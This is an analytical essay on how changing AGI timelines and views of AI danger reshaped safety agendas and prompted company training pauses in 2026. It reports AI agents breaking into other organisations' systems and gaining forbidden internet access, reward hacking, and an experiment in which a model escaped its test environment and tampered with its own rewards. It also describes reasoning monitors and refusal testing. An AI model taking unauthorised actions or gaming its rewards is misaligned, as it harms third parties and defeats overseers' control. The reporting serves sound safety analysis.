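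An argument from the second half of 2026 assumes a much shorter timeline, in which AI automates much of AI research during 2027 and superintelligence arrives around early 2028 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. If the leading company fails to solve alignment during that burst of progress, avoiding a catastrophe may require a pause or strict limits within the next 6 to 12 months. On this view, people without technical training should press AI companies to slow down voluntarily, or persuade California to make them. Lobbying Congress or the Trump administration becomes a leading option only after a disaster roughly ten times as severe as the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The argument also recommends that technical researchers outside the companies measure how much AI research is automated and how companies divide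 their computing power, or investigate incidents and signs of misalignment from inside them.

The forecasts need careful comparison because they use different milestones and conditions:

| When | Milestone | Median | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, December 2024 | AI can do 95% of the remote work of 2022 | End of 2027 | 3 years |
| Jurkovic, soon afterwards | Superintelligence, as Metaculus defines it | Mid-2029 | About 4½ years |
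| Jurkovic, February 2026 | AI can do 95% of the remote work of 2022 | End of 2029 | Just under 4 years |
| Argument for a pause, second half of 2026 | Superintelligence, if nobody slows AI down | Early 2028 | 1 to 2 years |

The two dates for superintelligence are more than a year apart, partly because Jurkovic's mid-2029 date allowed for treaties, pauses, sabotage and war, whereas the early-2028 date excludes any deliberate slowdown.

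Early 2028 is close to the date Jurkovic first gave for AGI. In December 2024, a reader who accepted that date could plan to spend a year getting hired by an AI company and two more years helping it safely hand research over to AI agents. A reader in late 2026 who expects superintelligence in early 2028 doesn't have time for that plan. The shorter time remaining therefore explains the move towards emergency measures better than a change in the expected date does.

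But the forecast doesn't explain the choice of emergency measure. Jurkovic left the AI safety community off his 2024 list of important players because he thought outsiders without money, status or special knowledge would have little influence. The 2026 argument gives some of those outsiders a central role, which makes sense only if company leaders or Californian politicians might listen to them. The argument also assumes that failing to solve alignment would lead to catastrophe. Someone who shared the forecast but expected companies to ignore all pressure, or expected alignment to be easy, would have little reason to join the campaign.

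There is little evidence that any of this advice changed people's work. Jurkovic recalls that many people mentioned his 2024 recommendations to him, and he thinks the recommendations helped them plan their careers. But according to the 2026 argument, most non-technical people in AI safety were still working on projects unlikely to produce results within a year.

Jurkovic's warnings became more urgent that autumn. According to *Worse than Covid?* (2026), he told his family in an open letter at Thanksgiving that there was about a 20% chance people would not live to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. He asked them to store about two weeks of food and water, and to keep cash at home in case online banking failed. These preparations depended on the particular kinds of damage he was picturing as well as on the date. He pointed out that AI systems had already hacked several companies that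 year.

### Open Philanthropy's 20-year window

In 2016 Open Philanthropy decided to make risks from advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016) announced the plan in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Open Philanthropy's later guide to its work on the subject, he also argued there that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was more than 10%.

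That was more definite than the funder's earlier position. A first, brief review by Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, had found it plausible that such systems would appear "some time this century". *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a version of the review published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, cited surveys in which many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines being able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years. The early end of that range fell before 2036, so the new forecast put a number on a possibility the funder had known about. It isn't clear that Karnofsky had moved his expected date much.

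He used the number to discount the value of the work. In his essay on the decision, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he compared the cause with the funder's work on US policy and judged that the cause's other advantages more than made up for having only a 10% chance of being relevant within 20 years. At those odds, the work must do at least ten times as much good as the alternative if it turns out to be relevant. His decision depended on both the forecast and his estimate of how much the work could achieve.

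Part of that estimate concerned how neglected the area was. Coefficient Giving had tried to identify every important researcher, funder and institution in it, and Karnofsky concluded that they were doing far less than they productively could. He also saw an unusually large difference between the best and worst outcomes of transformative AI, and could think of no other development as likely to change the world so much in the same period.

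He had changed his mind about other things as well. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote later in 2016, covers the importance of AI risk, particularly the problem of giving AI the right values; the promise of the people and ideas of effective altruism; and how to judge a project, including how much weight to give to measurements and regular feedback on results. The third change could have made it possible to fund AI safety without any new forecast, because a funder that insists on measurable results will find few projects to support that address a danger that may be decades away.

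Karnofsky called a 20-year window "urgent" and treated a possible deadline that far away as a reason to start at once on work that might be slow. He thought philanthropy was well suited to long-term investments with a low chance of success, and knew of many cases in which it had taken a very long time to pay off. Hobbhahn later used a deadline of two or three years as a reason to put fundamental research second. An earlier deadline can therefore lead a funder to start slow work they would otherwise have postponed, or to avoid it if there is too little time to finish.

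### 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours turned its focus to AGI in 2025, after several company leaders had sharply changed their public forecasts. In November 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the rate of progress would continue. In January 2025, he said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Hassabis's estimate for AGI shortened from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to three to five years in January.

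Advocates of the earlier dates pointed to a new way of training models to reason, in which developers gave them problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct solutions. On a set of science questions written for people with doctorates, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing in 2023. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1 was answering about 70% correctly, roughly as well as specialists in each field. The new method brought the expected date forward and also changed how people pictured advanced AI, from a chatbot that imitates text to a system that works through long problems.

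One advocate, who had written about AGI since 2014, recalled that AGI within five years had seemed very unlikely then. By 2025 the advocate considered the next five years unusually important, because investment, computing power and the number of researchers could not keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030. Either AI would become good enough by then to speed up its own development, or progress would probably slow.

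This forecast complicates career advice more than a median of 2030 would suggest. If AGI doesn't arrive by about 2030, it could take much longer, because the growth that made an early arrival likely will have weakened. A student could therefore reasonably prepare for both the period before 2030 and the one after, perhaps by taking an immediately useful job and returning to long training if AI progress stalls. Advising every student to take such a job, without planning for later training, would prepare them only for the first period.

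The timing of 80,000 Hours' decision fits the view that shorter AI timelines prompted it, but it fits almost as well with the view that reasoning models had made the dangers easier to see. A stall in progress would help distinguish the two explanations, because an organisation moved mainly by timelines would then return some of its effort to other problems.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long known for mathematical work on alignment, instead moved from research to policy and communication. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that human extinction is the default outcome if governments don't stop the development of superintelligence. Its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% if there is no "aggressive near-term policy response".

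A figure that high can come from expecting AI to arrive soon or from expecting alignment to take a long time to solve. Suppose MIRI's researchers had once expected superintelligence in 30 years and a solution to alignment in 25. They would have had reason to give up on research as the main plan if they had moved the arrival date to 15 years away, or if they had kept it at 30 and decided that alignment would take 60. Either change leads to a campaign for a halt, so the switch from research to policy is not by itself evidence of shorter timelines.

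### Did longer forecasts bring back slow work?

If shorter timelines push people out of slow projects, longer ones should bring some of them back. The winter of 2025–26 was a chance to test this. In January 2026, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian article, reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to program fully autonomously in the early 2030s, rather than in 2027 as in their original scenario. They expected superintelligence around 2034. Kokotajlo said that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published the scenario, and had since lengthened a little more.

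Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risks, told the newspaper that many other people had pushed their timelines back over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. He also thought society's inertia would delay any complete transformation.

These revisions should have strengthened the case for projects due to finish between the old and new dates. When Jurkovic's median moved to the end of 2029, a project due in 2028 or 2029, such as a two-year master's degree begun in autumn 2026, went from probably too late to probably in time. Yet he kept his advice to skip intermediate steps. One possible reason is that he still gave about a 50% chance of AGI before 2030, and people who think their work matters more if AGI arrives early can reasonably keep planning for that.

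An *AI 2027* forecaster agreed with a critic that the scenario's dates had been somewhat too early, but didn't think events would look very different in 2029, the forecaster's own median, or in 2032, the combined median of the rest of the team. A delay of two to five years left the forecaster's view of the danger mostly unchanged, but it would have given people time to complete projects that the original scenario ruled out.

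About three months after releasing the model behind its longer forecasts, AI Futures Project shortened them again, moving Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount. The reasons included a new version of METR's measurements and results from recently tested models. Three months is too short for a university to design a course or for a student to finish one. Even if the longer forecasts had persuaded many people to return to slow work, little of it would have started before the forecasts changed.

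Slow work continued in the meantime. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of staff at Coefficient Giving, defends bringing people into the field and helping them become useful. Eleven people at the funder work on this, a third of its AI risk staff. The author values the work on the grounds that it has been and remains extremely effective, and complains that many people in AI safety and effective altruism seem less excited about doing it than the funder is about supporting it. This is evidence that a major funder kept paying for slow work while timelines were short, so its support can't count as a return to slow work after they lengthened.

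*Views on when AGI comes* argues for projects suited to a wait of 20 or 50 years, but it gives no example of anyone changing agendas after revising their timeline by two or three years.

People also disagree about what would count as good news. One person suggested using 2028 as the date for judging whether progress had been much slower than expected. A critic objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. An uneventful 2028 would be close to what those people already expected, so it would give them little reason to start 20-year projects.

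There is therefore no clear case of longer timelines leading to a return to slow work. The revisions to forecasts were a poor test of this, because they were small and short-lived. A better test would need forecasts to lengthen by about a decade and stay there for several years.

### Calls to pace development in 2026

In 2026 people inside AI companies began citing fast progress as a reason to slow down. Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and Altman said in late July that they might need to hold back voluntarily to let society catch up. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was among them.

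Not all the signatories were asking for a halt. The blogger Zvi reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most of them want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, and want its benefits in medicine and science. But they fear a sudden explosion of progress. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. He took "pacing" to mean that nobody should disable the brakes, or attach a rocket engine to the car unless they can switch it off.

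The letter is mainly about takeoff speed. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research in 2027 and someone who expects this in 2033 could both sign it, because both would prefer the steps that follow to take years rather than weeks. The earlier date makes the request more urgent but doesn't change it.

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he was worried nobody was prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence kept rising rapidly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace" until developers agree on safety standards. He thought AI would soon be able to improve itself without human help.

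Amodei made the fullest case six days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*, he argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, partly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He wrote that slower development would still seem fast, and that people had to use the extra time well. Over the previous few months, he had become convinced that addressing the risks would take more caution than Anthropic had so far shown.

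Amodei's timeline had changed less than his tone. In January 2025 he expected powerful AI in two to three years, or sometime in 2027 or around the start of 2028. In September 2026 he feared that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The milestones are different, but the second period falls inside the first.

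Hassabis' forecasts follow the same pattern. In January 2025 he estimated 2028 to 2030, and in October 2026 he estimated late 2028 to late 2029. He also supported the broad direction of Amodei's essay. For both men, the biggest change was that less time was left to prepare. Amodei had also seen AI agents attack Hugging Face, a target nobody had given them, and he used the incident to explain what more capable agents might do. His call to slow down therefore rests on both the speed of progress and this kind of harm.

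The proposals were modest. Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so they could check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices. He asked other companies to do the same and to agree on common standards. Altman said OpenAI would accept similar oversight. Evaluators can begin within months, so this work suits a short deadline, but it would also be useful with a longer one.

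Other plans would limit development more directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers the US government four options. The first and easiest is a temporary ban on making the most advanced models more capable, including those companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones. AI Futures Project regards the ban as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume safely.

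The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would rather tie the decision to events. Its researchers propose that experts identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to create severe risks and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as running existing models and developing new applications. People who disagree about timelines can support this policy because nothing has to slow down until a company crosses a threshold. Timelines mainly affect how soon the experts need to have the thresholds ready.

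Concern about safety may not be the only reason for these calls. A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only days before, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Some observers connected the warning with the company's efforts to attract investors. A warning about very powerful AI can make its developer look more valuable, and the filing gave Anthropic a commercial interest in its public image. The timing makes the company's words weaker evidence of concern than a costly change in its behaviour would be, though it doesn't establish that the concern was insincere.

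Resignation is one such change. Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic for three years, left the industry shortly before Amodei published the essay. He said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he explained his decision by accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Someone who shared his timeline but trusted the companies would not have had his reason to leave.

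The wider industry had not clearly changed direction. In September OpenAI still aimed to build an automated AI researcher in less than two years. Investors had put $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence and $50 million into Inherent, new firms working on AI that improves itself. President Trump rejected the case for further controls, arguing that AI needed only a strong and smart president and that doubts about its development could help China.

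According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. Shortly before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's model Claude, though the proof has not yet been verified. Wang wanted the industry to prioritize safety, alignment and security, and to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. In response to Wang, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said that action couldn't wait until 2027, and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

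## Where have changed views of the danger reordered agendas?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic then published unusually detailed accounts of which work they had paused, which staff they had moved and for how long. The dates help show whether the companies had changed their view of the danger, were responding to bad publicity, or had come to expect powerful AI sooner.

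### The incidents and the pauses

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports a break-in by Meta's Muse, disclosed on 5 August, and three by Google's Gemini in May, which Google disclosed only in September. That month an OpenAI research model also gained internet access it was not supposed to have. None of these incidents had done significant damage by the end of November, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

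Most of the pauses that followed affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Pretraining is the earlier stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. The dates in the table come mainly from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

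| Began | What the company paused or moved | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features | Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month |
| After the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
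| After the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| After the July disclosures | Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| After the July disclosures | Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
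| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, but its pauses were over by October. Anthropic was still delaying pretraining at the end of November.

### Anthropic's changes in April

Anthropic dates the move of the 150 engineers to early April, more than three months before OpenAI's announcement, which suggests it was not a response to the break-ins. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported it alongside the summer's pauses. Anthropic's security team had decided the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough for well-resourced attackers to want it, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale ordinary access controls could not handle. Gizmodo notes that around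 the same time, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns.

Some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and every team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work. Anthropic says it did this because its threat model had changed, and it now believed that model theft and harm by its own AI agents were both more likely. It gives no arrival date for transformative AI, although the security team did act on a kind of forecast, having "seen where agentic AI use was heading".

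The April freeze had a different cause. Anthropic had been creating reinforcement-learning tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded a model for cheating. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which might teach the model to hide what it is really thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as exploitable rewards or broken instructions, and reinstated them only after repairs. In February, it had already thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model showed signs of reward hacking.

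Neither change could have been a reaction to the summer's publicity. The April work also shows how specific a belief about danger can be. Anthropic spent the spring protecting its models from thieves and its internal systems from its own agents, then wrote in August that this effort had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. For most tests, the company had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

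### A familiar danger in a new place

Both companies already believed that a misaligned model might take harmful actions nobody had asked for. Anthropic attributes its incidents to two failures it had described in documents about earlier models. One was motivated reasoning, in which models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a reckless willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. OpenAI had been monitoring agents used inside the company and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities, but not every test or training run in which a model could use tools.

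The companies changed their view of where a known danger would appear. Both extended real-time monitoring to tests and training tasks that had previously had less of it. Anthropic also asked outside testers to check before each test that the model was properly isolated, and to tell the model what it was and wasn't allowed to do. Little of this would have seemed urgent to someone who expected the first serious incident to involve a customer using a finished product to commit a crime.

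Anthropic's estimate of how likely or severe the danger is seems to have risen too. It wrote that improving its cyber defences was even more urgent than it had believed. OpenAI began to demand stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Neither company published a probability from before or after the incidents, so readers can't tell how much either estimate changed.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treats misuse and misaligned action as separate routes to cyber harm, with separate safeguards for each. It trained its Astra model to refuse dangerous requests more often, to limit misuse. In tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To guard against misaligned action, OpenAI uses monitors that read a model's reasoning and stop suspicious activity. It estimates that monitoring in its research environments adds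 roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A developer worried only about misuse would have much less reason to accept that expense.

The three company reports don't mention coups or the gradual loss of human influence, two threats that researchers had described in detail in 2025. OpenAI will at first give only a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, a safeguard that might even worry someone who fears a coup.

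### What Anthropic learned about the cause

Anthropic also investigated why a model would behave like this. It suspected that training on tasks that reward cheating was part of the cause, so it trained a model on 80 real tasks of this kind. It then put the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment, attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to others, and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

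The experiment is good evidence that flawed tasks *can* produce this behaviour, because the researchers changed the training and compared the results. It is weaker evidence about what caused the actual incidents, because Anthropic chose the 80 tasks for their flaws, and flawed tasks make up a much smaller part of its normal training. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment, or even of these incidents.

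If the explanation is right, some of the most useful work is checking training tasks before a model learns from them. This fits what Hägele and colleagues concluded, that researchers should pay relatively more attention to reward hacking. But Anthropic had been repairing its tasks since the spring, so the experiment gave it more reason to continue an agenda it had already chosen.

### Models that proved easier or harder to align

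OpenAI's release decisions moved in both directions as its tests suggested that particular models were easier or harder to align. In the first case, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very difficult hacking tasks, along with tempting but off-limits targets. Without production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and decided that, with the new safeguards, it was safe enough to release.

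Less than four weeks later, OpenAI halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

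Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile worried about unreleased models. Exame reports that some of these models were more capable than any public one but harder to control in internal tests, citing Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of the companies' discussions. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside their laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, but neither had decided to do either for the whole next generation. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued for limiting the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them.

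These are judgements about individual models, and they moved releases by weeks or months. Neither company needed a new theory of alignment to make them. Good test results for one model are also limited evidence about another. In September, after OpenAI had reported Astra's clean results, a different research model gained unauthorised internet access.

### Was it the publicity?

The public record doesn't show how much of OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in came from private alarm and how much from public embarrassment. OpenAI says it restricted its models immediately after the incident, but it announced its role only about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Anthropic began its own investigation because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found the three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 earlier test runs.

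Google's case suggests that publicity can affect what a company discloses as well as what it does. Gemini's break-ins took place in May, and Google reported them in September after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

The delay to Astra is harder to explain as damage control, because Astra had nothing to do with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI slowed the model's development because early tests suggested it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading AI company has committed to slowing one of its own models over such abilities. Still, OpenAI announced the delay on 7 August, 17 days after admitting to the break-in, when it had strong reasons to look careful.

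The pauses disrupted OpenAI's work, which suggests that the company wanted to do more than look responsible. In an interview reported in Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had slowed several runs and gone through a "very painful" overhaul of its processes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before training resumed.

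But outsiders had limited means of checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this.

Staffing at OpenAI is another reason for caution. The *Financial Times* reported in August that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and had moved senior members elsewhere. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the company denied this and said the leaders of this research all reported to its head of safety. However, several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems. A pause in training is weak evidence that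 a company has permanently given safety a larger share of its staff.

Helen Toner thought OpenAI's pause was a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she describes pacing as giving developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether they choose to or have to. On that definition, a pause is long enough once the safeguards are ready, whether that takes two weeks or more than six months. A developer's motive for pausing matters less than whether it meets the standard and whether outsiders can check that it has.

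### Did earlier arrival dates cause the summer's pauses?

If shorter timelines explain the pauses, some forecast should have moved at about the same time, and the companies should have mentioned it. The AI Futures Project did bring its expected dates slightly forward in August. Anthropic wrote that month about growing capabilities, and OpenAI mentioned "rapid progress in our internal research" alongside the break-in and Astra's test results. But neither company gave an arrival date for AGI in these reports or said that its forecast had changed.

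In September, Brockman forecast that many models might be able to break into a company's working systems within perhaps six months. This gives other organisations a deadline for repairing their software, which would be the same even if AGI were ten years away.

The conditions for ending the pauses are better evidence of why they began. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August because its new safety and security requirements were in place. Stronger isolation and monitoring make another break-in less likely, but they don't delay AGI. If OpenAI had stopped mainly because it expected AGI sooner, that reason would still have applied when training resumed.

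Expecting a nearer deadline could still have led OpenAI to do the security work at once instead of next year. Astra's results were evidence both that AI was advancing quickly and that a misaligned model could do more damage, so they could have changed both beliefs. But OpenAI's rules for Astra depended on a particular dangerous ability. A model that had improved just as much at mathematics, but not at hacking, would not have crossed the company's cybersecurity threshold. Beliefs about the danger therefore explain the summer's pauses better than beliefs about the date.

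thezvi describes a similar mixture outside the companies. Many people became far more alarmed as they learned about the Hugging Face break-in, and the post suggests that they had reason to, given what they had believed about the difficulty of alignment, the capabilities of AI, and the quality of supervision at the leading companies. Someone could have revised all three estimates after one incident, without having a separate reason to change their timeline.

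### Anthropic's delay in November

Speed was much more prominent when Anthropic delayed its next model. Amodei, the company's head, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that its basic strategy remains the same but that "now everything is happening faster". He says the company delayed the model because it had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, not because of an incident. He promises to extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

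Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and was moving over 100 more. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. The article also reports that Anthropic had recently suspended the public release of new frontier models.

One of Anthropic's new rules is about takeoff speed. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that would make future models more capable. The wait is meant to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Amodei thinks that models can't yet build their successors without people but may be able to in the near future. UNN notes that he had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Someone who expected the next few generations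 of AI to arrive slowly would have little reason to adopt this rule.

Some forecasts moved to earlier dates at the same time, partly because of METR's recent report on faster progress at Anthropic, and Amodei knew how fast his own company was moving without reading a forecast. In this case a belief about speed probably did affect the company's plans. But he put much of the extra time into preventing theft and misalignment, and a date alone would not explain why he chose those.

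Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thinks they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, so the delay would use up about 12% to 23% of such a lead. The financial cost is less clear. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the announcement, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though other news may have helped the price.

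Some readers doubted that the pause was a real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public promise. A third, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that moving researchers to safety work is also a sacrifice, and that Anthropic's position had become more comfortable. OpenAI had slowed down by a similar amount that autumn, and Chinese companies seemed to be falling behind. Anthropic therefore had less to lose by being cautious, and could have delayed even if Amodei's views on timelines and danger had stayed the same.

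Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it withdrew that promise under competitive pressure in February 2026. Amodei still thinks a general pause in AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, but writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it "ever came to believe differently".

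This action crux is about the danger and doesn't directly involve the arrival date. RogerDearnaley illustrates why Anthropic might stop only after a large change of mind. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and 60% if a rival does. Stopping unilaterally would then lower the chance of a good outcome, and would make sense only if Anthropic's estimate for itself fell below 60%. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why the company would notice if it couldn't. Without a published test for that belief, outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to stopping.
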